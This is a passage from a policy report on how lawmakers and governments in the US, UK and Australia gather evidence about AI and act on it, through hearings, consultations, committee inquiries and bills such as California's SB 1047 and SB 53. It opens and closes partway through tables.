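| Participation | 0 = interruptions prevent free participation; 1 = the speaker can take part normally | 1 | 0 |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason; 1 = a reason not clearly linked to the demand; 2 = one complete argument; 3 = two or more | 1 | 1 |
| Content of justification | 0 = appeals to the interests of a group; 1 = neutral; 2 = appeals to the common good or to helping the worst off | 1 | 1 |
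| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0 = only negative remarks; 1 = neutral; 2 = positive | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | 0 = dismissive; 1 = neutral; 2 = positive | 0 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignores them; 1 = mentions but belittles them; 2 = treats them neutrally; 3 = values them | 1 | 0 |
| Constructive politics | 0 = holds to a position; 1 = offers a compromise for another occasion; 2 = offers one on the question at hand | 0 | 0 |

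The totals are 5 and 4 out of 15. Graham argued for an agency because it would be nimble, but did not explain how that would make AI safer. Montgomery never answered this point, but Graham barely gave her the chance, so some of her low marks are his fault. When he then asked about licences, she conceded that some AI tools might need one. A coder who included that reply might give her 2 on the last item.

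Yet in under a minute, senators learned from the exchange that OpenAI and IBM disagreed about whether to create a regulator. A more courteous conversation might have taken much longer to reveal this. The index measures how people argue and does not score plain requests for facts, because they contain no demand. A low score is therefore weak evidence that nobody learned anything.

### What senators took from the "Oversight of AI" hearings

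The May session was the first of six that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The other five covered legislation, principles for regulation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all 15 hours of testimony, looking for beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes.

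Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The article gives 21 witnesses in one place and 16 participants in another, so the counts here use the 21 names listed in its appendix.

| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry, current or former, alone or with another category | 5 |
| Academia, with no technology industry label | 4 |
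| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

The industry had 13 of the 21 witnesses, a majority, if the second row is counted as industry, and 8, or 38%, if it is not. That row includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. They appeared at the insiders' hearing and were critical of how the companies behaved.

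Still, the witness list was unusual. Nine of the 21 witnesses (43%) were company executives, counting Roger Lynch of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, compared with 9% from corporations in Ban and colleagues' records. The only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state. No federal officials testified, though they normally make up a quarter of witnesses. Ban and colleagues' theory would predict more of them when the same party controls the Senate and the White House, as it did then. Perhaps the subcommittee saw no agency as responsible for AI, but six hearings are too few to tell.

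Leach found three shared understandings. The first was that AI would bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. This is Leach's best evidence that senators absorbed what companies told them.

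The second understanding was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the AI "genie" was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although experts had called for one. The third was what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies advance American values and that strict rules would help China. Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake-detection company, warned against copying China's "state-driven approach", and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

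The order of the remarks weakens the case that senators learned these ideas from industry witnesses. Booker and Coons both spoke at the first hearing, while Dally spoke at the third and Gupta at the fifth. The senators may have already held both ideas, or picked them up from lobbyists, the press or one another. Leach quotes representative remarks but does not count how often each idea appeared or compare these hearings with ones where industry was absent. The study is good evidence of what people at the hearings took for granted, but much weaker evidence of where they got those ideas.

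Leach also claims that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But in September 2023, between the second and third hearings, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most advanced models and could slow a company down by refusing it a licence.

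Some of Leach's premises about AI now look wrong. Leach says that AI models copy rather than learn, that they reproduce existing knowledge rather than create any, and that the technology will never live up to the industry's promises. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, worked out by thousands of AI agents (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). A model could not have copied that proof from its training data, because nobody had written one. The senators who spoke in 2023 of AI making important discoveries were closer to the truth than Leach allows.

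Other criticisms do not depend on what AI can do. AI has not cured cancer, and even large benefits might go mainly to a few companies while the harms fall on other people. Leach's objection to "inevitable" has gained some support. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently choose to go more slowly, though one company's delay is little evidence that all of them would.

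### What closed doors change

In autumn 2023, while the subcommittee was questioning witnesses in public, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed AI Insight Forums. He organised them with one fellow Democrat and two Republicans, and they invited executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. More than 60 senators came to the first, on 13 September, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The organisers ran the discussion, and other senators could submit questions only in writing. Hawley refused to attend and called the event a "giant cocktail party" for big technology companies.

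The argument for closed sessions is that they remove the audience for grandstanding, so a senator can ask a basic question without looking foolish and an executive can admit to a problem without frightening investors. Research on other institutions supports part of this. *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), by Jürg Steiner and colleagues, applied the Discourse Quality Index to parliamentary debates in several countries. Speakers were more respectful towards opponents' positions in closed committees, but justified their own demands more fully in public. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, examined the committee that sets US interest rates. Committee members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew that transcripts of their meetings would be published.

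The forums probably gained less candour than these cases suggest. Executives at the first one spoke in front of dozens of senators and several direct competitors, any of whom could talk to reporters afterwards. Senators could not question guests directly, so they had little chance to test an answer or admit confusion. Schumer later said that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Senators learned little from this, and would have learned more from a follow-up question about licences or liability.

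Privacy also makes it harder for others to use what a witness says. Guests' written statements from the forums became public, but the discussion did not, so outside experts could not correct mistakes made in it. Public testimony leaves a record that people can hold against the speaker, as they did when Altman retreated from the licensing he had proposed at the May 2023 hearing. The forums contributed to the bipartisan roadmap of May 2024, which called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and left most questions about regulation to the committees. The roadmap showed what the four organisers had agreed on, but readers could not trace each recommendation to the discussion behind it.

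It may be best to combine private briefings, where members can ask basic questions, with open hearings, where companies have to commit to positions on the record. The Senate did something like this in late 2023, but the briefings and hearings had different leaders and largely separate results.

### Have any lawmakers changed their minds?

No published study appears to have asked members of Congress what they believed about AI before and after a hearing. The closest evidence is the licensing framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. Witnesses at the first hearing recommended licensing or a new regulator, and less than four months later the two senators proposed both. The witnesses may have persuaded them, or the senators, who had both spent years criticising social media companies, may have already favoured strong regulation and invited witnesses who would support it.

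Experiments on other subjects show that politicians can respond to information. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer found that members of a US state legislature who were randomly chosen for staff briefings on particular bills were more likely to co-sponsor them. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But these were private sessions on narrow questions, and in Brazil the research supported a cheap policy that few people would oppose. At a Senate hearing on AI, members who already have allies and donors hear conflicting testimony about the future in front of cameras.

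*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports an experiment in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some legislators received expert information, some a story about a person affected by AI, and others only basic information. They were about equally likely to click through to further material after the story and the expert information, and less likely after the basic message. Clicks show interest rather than learning, but the result suggests that a witness with a vivid story can get legislators to look further into AI as well as an expert can, whether or not the story is typical.

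## Do inquiries and public consultations change government plans for AI?

On 14 September 2026, a UK parliamentary committee called for a wide-ranging AI bill. Eleven weeks later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated to another committee that countries should agree on international principles before Britain wrote such a law. Governments often turn down committee recommendations and sometimes act on them later, so the inquiry's apparent failure is hard to judge without knowing what usually happens to such recommendations.

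### What usually happens to committee recommendations

In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), Meghan Benton and Meg Russell measured whether seven House of Commons select committees changed government plans between 1997 and 2010. They coded each recommendation in a sample of the committees' reports by the kind of action it called for and how far it departed from existing policy. They then rated the government's written reply on a scale from full acceptance to outright rejection, with a middle category for replies that neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. Finally, they looked for evidence that the government had done what the committee asked.

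*The impact of house of commons select committees*, a summary by the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the study, reports that the government accepted around 40% of select committees' recommendations and carried out a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than average. About a third of those for significant changes succeeded, a higher share than one would expect from the common view that governments ignore committees.

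These figures can overstate influence. Around 40% of recommendations asked for a small change or for the government to continue what it was doing. Ministers may also accept a recommendation because they had already decided to do it. Committees want to look effective, so they have a reason to ask for what they expect to get. A simple count also gives a request for better statistics the same weight as a request for a new regulator.

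The figures also miss seven other kinds of influence, which Benton and Russell identified from more than 50 interviews with people in Parliament and government. Committees contribute to wider debate, draw evidence together, push an issue up a minister's list of priorities and improve openness within and between departments. They also hold ministers to account, expose failures and generate fear. Fear works before any hearing takes place, when an official drops a weak plan because a minister might have to defend it to a committee. The figures can't include such cases because there is no recommendation to count. The Institute for Government later studied three committees through more than 40 interviews and advised committees to spend more time cultivating their "softer" sources of influence.

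### Three UK inquiries that asked for an AI law

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made the first of these requests in August 2023. In an interim report on AI governance, it asked for a short, focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, in which the government lists its planned laws. The Conservative government left AI out of the speech and kept to its plan for existing regulators to apply non-binding principles. That same month, it hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to create them by the time the next inquiry reported.

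That inquiry, by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, began in July 2025. The committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, held ten sessions with witnesses and received more than 70 written submissions, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It concluded that the law puts too much responsibility on organisations that use AI systems and too little on the companies that design them. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations. That is a fairly long list, since Benton and Russell's totals give an average of about 13 recommendations to central government per report.

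The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the main requests in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It wanted a bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, a ban on uses incompatible with human rights and a single independent regulator with the power to impose penalties. But regulators giving evidence to the committee in February 2026 stressed funding and closer cooperation, and warned that legal powers alone would not be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none is dedicated to it.

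The government replied on 20 November, six days after its two-month deadline. Its response emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is close to the Conservative position of 2023.

Two days before that reply, a third committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in UK law on AI safety. For example, developers give the AI Security Institute access to new models voluntarily, and no law requires them to report incidents or lets the government halt a release. The committee proposed new legislation alongside an international convention.

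Burnham set out his own position on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs. He proposed four principles: humans keep control of AI systems, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the practical steps: Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

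The table compares the main requests with what the government had done by 2 December. The grades in the last column are the author's own, loosely based on Benton and Russell's scale.

| Request | Committee | Government position | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated AI bill | Human Rights | International principles first, no timetable for a bill | Not accepted for now |
| A single AI regulator | Human Rights | Existing regulators keep their roles | Not accepted |
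| Legal powers to gain access to models | Business | Offers developers help with evaluation | Partly met, without legal powers |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Business | Seeks international agreement on rapid reporting | Partly met, without a duty |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Business | One of the four principles | Partly met, without a duty |
| Power to halt a release | Business | No such power announced | Not accepted so far |
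| A leading role in international agreements | Both | Manchester Compact planned for November 2027 | Accepted |

The one request graded as accepted was already government policy. In September, about two months before the business committee reported, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted a single set of global principles for advanced AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports. If anything, the government influenced the committee, since the committee called for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a convention.

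It's too early to judge the business committee's report as a whole, because the prime minister spoke only 12 days after it came out. The refusals also have causes other than weak evidence from the committees. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. This disagreement makes the government harder for a committee to persuade.

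### Did the committees shape Burnham's principles?

The business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham at the hearing that the four principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister instead credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and advice from the AI Security Institute. Each explanation suited the man who gave it, because committee chairs like to show results and a prime minister preparing for a summit would rather cite world leaders and technical experts than a backbench report.

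The similar wording doesn't settle the question either. The committee wrote that frontier AI was "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". The institute warned in its 29 November letter to Burnham that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". But people in AI safety had used phrases like these for years, and both documents drew on the same events. Transparency, incident reporting and outside testing were also standard proposals long before either inquiry.

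The hearing itself probably had some effect. Burnham said he had taken considerable advice before speaking, had decided to start "a new conversation" about AI in front of the committee and would publish the institute's letter that afternoon. A committee appearance gives ministers a deadline for having something to say. Burnham might have made the same announcement elsewhere a week later, so the hearing may have mostly affected the timing.

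### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

In a consultation, unlike an inquiry, the government chooses the questions and often names the answer it prefers. The UK government did so in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation that opened on 17 December 2024. Training an AI model usually involves copying large amounts of text, images or music. UK law already allowed copying for computer analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. The government asked about four options, numbered 0 to 3, and preferred option 3. This would let AI developers copy any work they had lawful access to unless its owner had opted out, and would require developers to be more open about what they had used.

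The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with more than 11,500 responses, around 10,000 of them through the online questionnaire. The government published the results that December in a statement of progress to Parliament.

| Option | Share of online responses |
|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law unchanged | 7% |
| 1. Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2. Allow copying with no opt-out | 0.5% |
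| 3. Allow copying unless the owner opts out (preferred) | 3% |

The government did not adopt the option that 88% chose. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* of March 2026, it dropped the opt-out as its preferred way forward but did not replace it, saying that it needed more evidence. The responses may have helped to bring about that change.

Some of the objections were serious regardless of how many people raised them. Photographers and writers pointed out that they had no reliable way to opt out, because copies of their work appear on websites they don't control. Musicians had the same problem with recordings uploaded by other people. The preferred option was supposed to be a compromise, but the creative industries rejected it and some leading AI companies wanted something else. OpenAI, for example, argued for a broad exception to copyright.

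### Separating the responses from the Lords and the artists

In early 2025, people were replying to the consultation while the House of Lords was amending a bill on data and well-known artists were campaigning against the opt-out. The order of events helps to separate the effects of these three pressures.

The Lords first defeated the government on 28 January, four weeks before the consultation closed. Peers backed amendments by Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member, that would have made AI developers follow UK copyright law and disclose which works they had used. The government had the Commons remove the amendments. By early May, newspapers were reporting that ministers no longer preferred the opt-out. The Lords defeated the government four more times between 12 May and 4 June. The later votes can't have caused a retreat that had already begun, though the January vote may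 have contributed to it.

The Lords had a clearer effect on the text of the law. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025 without Kidron's disclosure duty, but the Act required an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, and a progress statement within six. The government had offered the assessment and report in May, with a longer deadline. It published the progress statement in December 2025 and the report in March 2026 because of these provisions. Without them, ministers could have dropped the subject without publishing the 3% figure or stating a new position.

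The effect of the artists' campaign is much harder to separate from that of the consultation responses. On the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios, and newspapers across the country ran the same protest on their front pages. Creative organisations had spent the preceding weeks urging their members to reply. Part of the campaign's effect therefore came through the responses, and it may be impossible to say how much each achieved on its own. The campaign also reached ministers outside the consultation, because a protest by Elton John and Paul McCartney makes the news.

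An earlier episode suggests that the government could have retreated with far fewer responses. In a consultation that ended in January 2022, it asked about a similar exception and received fewer than 100 replies. That June it announced that it would let anyone copy works for computer analysis, for any purpose, with no opt-out. The creative industries protested, and in January 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the government to pause the plan. About two weeks later a minister told MPs that it would not go ahead. The government also retreated from the later plan, which drew more than 11,500 replies. In both cases it gave way to an organised industry with famous members and supporters in Parliament.

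Most likely, the responses and the campaign together ended the government's preference for an opt-out, and the Lords made it report publicly on what it would do next. A change of minister probably helped too. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who had launched the consultation, came to regret naming a preferred option. Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025 and promised a "reset", which was easier for someone who had not defended the original plan.

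### Australia's guardrails

The Australian government moved from a plan for binding AI rules to a decision against them. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, published *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* and gave the public a month to comment. The paper proposed ten duties for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping, human oversight and telling people when AI affects them. The government asked whether to write these duties into existing laws, pass a framework law that other laws could refer to, or create a single AI Act.

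Husic was building on a 2023 consultation that had drawn more than 500 submissions. The government had concluded in January 2024 that voluntary promises would not be enough for high-risk uses, and a Senate committee supported a dedicated AI law that November. But the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute.

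The government's priorities changed in the 14 months between the end of the 2024 consultation and the plan. Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic, who had wanted to legislate, lost his ministerial post, and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing law for gaps. Business groups made similar arguments, and the Trump administration was pressing other countries to regulate technology companies less.

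Much of what the government once planned to require survives as voluntary guidance. Husic had published a voluntary standard on the same day as the proposals, with nearly the same ten guardrails. In October 2025 the government condensed these into six recommended practices for businesses. Australian companies face no penalty under this guidance if they don't follow it.

In October 2025 the same government also ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, after the Productivity Commission had asked for views on one and writers and musicians had objected loudly. These artists knew what they stood to lose, whereas the guardrails would have protected people who might one day be harmed by a faulty AI system, most of whom did not know they were affected.

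### The US request for comments on an AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked the public to name the most important policy actions for an AI Action Plan. It published no draft or list of options with the request, so nobody can compare the plan before and after the comments. The White House later published just over 10,000 comments, more than the 8,700 reported at the deadline.

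An executive order of 23 January had already set the aim of strengthening America's dominance in AI and ordered officials to produce the plan within 180 days. The plan, published on 23 July, had more than 90 recommended actions, including several that companies had requested. OpenAI had asked for federal protection from state AI laws, and the plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funding. Anthropic had asked for stricter controls on chip exports and government testing of models for national security risks, and the plan included versions of both.

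This overlap is weak evidence that the comments influenced the plan. Republicans in Congress had spent the spring trying to block state AI laws, and export controls dated from the previous administration. The companies could also talk to officials directly. With 10,000 comments asking for many different things, some would have matched the plan even if officials had read none of them.

Copyright is a better test because many commenters asked for something the administration didn't want. More than 400 people in film, television and music signed a letter opposing any weakening of copyright for AI training, and thousands of individuals sent their own comments. The plan contained no recommendation on copyright. At its launch, Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. The number of objections may have discouraged the administration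 from putting that view in the plan, but it did not persuade the president.

### Why the number of responses is a poor guide

The law in both countries treats comments as arguments, not votes. When a US agency writes a binding regulation, it must respond to significant points raised in the comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if the agency ignores one. Sending the same letter a thousand times adds no new points for the agency to answer. The Action Plan was not a regulation, so officials had no such duty to respond to comments on it. In the UK, courts expect a public body to consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time, and consider the replies conscientiously, but a minister who has done all this may still side with the minority.

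In mass comment campaigns, organisations get supporters to send identical or similar letters to a government agency. *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), by Steven Balla and colleagues, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to these campaigns than to detailed comments from organisations. *The Case Against Mass E-mails* (2009), by Stuart Shulman, points to one likely reason. Shulman examined about 1,000 of the longest emails that supporters of the campaign group MoveOn had personalised before sending them to the same agency about mercury pollution. Only a tiny share contained new information that the agency might have used. The emails he didn't examine were probably even less useful, since he had picked those with the most added text.

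Detailed comments have an advantage partly because of who has the resources to write them. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined comments on dozens of lower-profile US regulations. Businesses and their associations sent 57% of the comments, and public interest groups 6%. Agencies were more likely to change a rule in the direction business wanted, especially when business made up a larger share of the commenters. These were mostly technical rules that the press ignored, so the pattern may be weaker for an issue as prominent as AI and copyright.

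People reply when they have a lot at stake, know about the consultation and belong to an organisation that tells them how to respond. A composer whose income is at risk has a much stronger reason to spend an evening on it than someone who might benefit slightly from better AI tools. This can badly distort the totals. If the public were evenly split between two options, but supporters of one were about seven times as likely to reply, they would supply 88% of the responses, the same share as chose mandatory licences in the UK consultation. Britons may well favour licences, but the consultation can't show whether they do.

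Large comment totals can also be fake. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions in favour of repeal under real people's names without their consent, and one college student had sent more than 7 million against it. The commission repealed the rules. Officials could once set aside identical letters and read the rest, but language models can now write thousands of differently worded letters at almost no cost.

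The share of respondents who support a proposal can still matter politically. If it is only 3%, the minister can expect a fight in Parliament, and opponents can quote the figure. It is more persuasive when those who object to the proposal have shown that they will keep opposing it, as the artists did. But a consultation is better suited to finding practical objections, such as the lack of a workable opt-out, than to measuring how many people hold a view. A government would do better to measure that by surveying a random sample.

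## What remains of an AI bill that fails?

In 1965 Abraham Ribicoff, a junior US senator, introduced a bill to strengthen federal regulation of car safety. It had 12 cosponsors but made no progress in committee. Early the next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, put much of the language from Ribicoff's bill into his own, which became law that year. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, by Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson, uses this example because the usual measures of legislative success would give Ribicoff no credit for his contribution.

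A failed bill is already written in legal language, so legislators can reuse it with little work. Its sponsor may reintroduce it in the next session, often in a weaker version. Legislators elsewhere may copy it, or a committee may insert it into a larger bill that is almost certain to pass. A governor who vetoes a bill may also ask experts to review the subject, and their report can become the basis for a new bill.

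Copying between states is easy to find when legislators don't change the wording. An investigation by USA Today and two partners found that legislators had copied 10,000 state bills wholesale from model legislation over eight years, according to Route Fifty (2022), a news site for state and local officials. Of those bills, 2,100 (21%) became law. MultiState estimates that less than 15% of state bills in general do, but the groups that write model bills also lobby for them, so the ready-made text may not be the reason for the higher rate.

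### Bills that become law inside other bills

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members try to attach other proposals to it. Political scientists call a bill that becomes law as part of another bill a "hitchhiker". In March 2020, for example, House members introduced a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act to coordinate federal research. It never passed on its own, but Congress included a version of it in the defence bill that became law in January 2021.

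Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, counted hitchhikers, bills that became law inside other bills, over two decades. They used software to search each law for the text of other bills from the same two-year Congress. They counted only complete bills, so a long bill that contributed two pages to a law did not qualify. About half of the bills that became law were hitchhikers, and more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members with at least one successful bill, and many of the additional members belonged to the minority party.

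Most bills still fail completely. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 become law on their own. If about 300 more become law as part of other bills, the success rate rises from 3% to 6%.

Hitchhiking has become more common since then. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the Senate bills that got past committee, about 550 in each Congress. In 2017–18, 36 of them became law inside other bills, and in 2021–22, 102 did. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* reports that more bills now become law this way than on their own. A drawback, according to Volden and Wiseman, is that leaders put together the large packages that carry these bills out of public view.

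Parts of a failed bill can become law in another bill, even one that the sponsor's party opposes. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp compared the final text of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, with more than 29,000 versions of bills from the same Congress. They traced many of its provisions to failed bills, some of them Republican, although no Republican voted for the Act. Its rules on openness in nursing homes, for example, came from a Republican bill that members of both parties had worked on for years in committee. That work is close to what Kingdon meant by softening up.

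The count of hitchhikers leaves out bills that legislators used only in part, and bills that came back in a later Congress. Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, tried to include both. They split every House bill from 1989 to 2015 into sections and compared each section with those introduced later, including in later Congresses. Their measure was the Jaccard coefficient, which divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either:

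$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Eatough and Preece scored pairs of sections by dividing the number of different words they shared by the number they contained together, and treated a score above 0.35 as a probable match. For example, two sections with 100 different words each and 60 in common would score 60/140, or 0.43. Eatough and Preece found 17,013 cases in which text from a bill that had not passed reappeared in another member's bill. In each Congress, the average member's text appeared in 1.8 other bills, of which 0.24 became law. Most of the reused text therefore went into bills that also failed, but 0.24 laws is still substantial compared with the 0.4 that the average member got from sponsoring bills directly.

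The method ignores word order and misses ideas that someone has rewritten from scratch. It also excludes cases where members revive their own bills, as happened in California. When two bills share text, that text may also have come from a third document.

Jeremy Gelman traced the ideas in seven landmark laws back to their earliest versions in Congress. According to *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress*, the Center for Effective Lawmaking's summary of the study, ideas that lingered on the agenda usually did so for only a few years. About 15% entered so late that nobody could identify a sponsor. A failed bill may therefore lose its usefulness fairly quickly, though Gelman looked only at ideas that eventually passed.

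### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Few if any models had used that much computing at the time.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill's successor a year later, describes the main duties the failed bill would have imposed. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or an attack on the power grid. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable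 risk. It would also have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year and given legal protection to employees who reported violations.

If a model caused death, injury or serious damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first fine could have been as high as $10 million.

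Wiener weakened the bill several times during 2024. He dropped a proposed state agency in favour of a smaller board, removed criminal penalties for perjury and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. He also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argue that this last change mattered a great deal. Since negligence law already requires reasonable care, the amended bill would mostly have spelled out how to meet an existing duty.

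Opponents still thought the bill would hurt small companies, discourage developers from publishing their models and intrude on national security, which is a federal matter. Supporters replied that it would legally require the large developers to keep promises they had already made. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, and at the end of August the legislature sent the final version to the governor, Gavin Newsom. Polls that presented both sides' arguments found majority support for the bill.

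Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted," and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

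### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to advise on new rules. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed the bill.

The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents to the government, and that outsiders evaluate their models. It also favoured wider protection for whistleblowers, but it did not endorse any bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted the irony that these recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed", except that the group barely discussed legal liability. Li had criticised the vetoed bill,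 so her support for many of the same measures is better evidence of their merit than another endorsement from Wiener's allies would have been.

Wiener had already started on a new bill, SB 53. The text he announced in February 2025 contained only two pieces of SB 1047: whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for university researchers and startups. In July, about three weeks after the group's final report, he added the main transparency duties. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they test for severe risks and what they do if they find them.

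In early September, to satisfy opponents, Wiener raised the bill's annual revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

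SB 53 met the veto message's demand for evidence, at least formally, because the working group had reviewed the research. But it used the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and placed its main duties only on companies with large revenues, so its coverage was arguably narrower. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations pointed this out in a letter to the legislature, quoting the working group's warning that small companies can build risky models. SB 53 also applied regardless of how anyone used a model, another feature Newsom had criticised.

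The bigger change was in what the bill required of companies. SB 53 had no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and much smaller fines. Newsom therefore probably cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered, although the two are connected. A governor can reasonably object to heavy duties aimed at the wrong companies and still accept light duties on those same companies. Transformer gives a simpler explanation for the veto, that Newsom gave in to industry pressure.

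### Which duties returned

New York and Illinois passed their own laws after SB 1047 failed. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from SB 53. The financial news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of that year.

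The table describes SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and the other three as signed. A dash means that the point is unconfirmed.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
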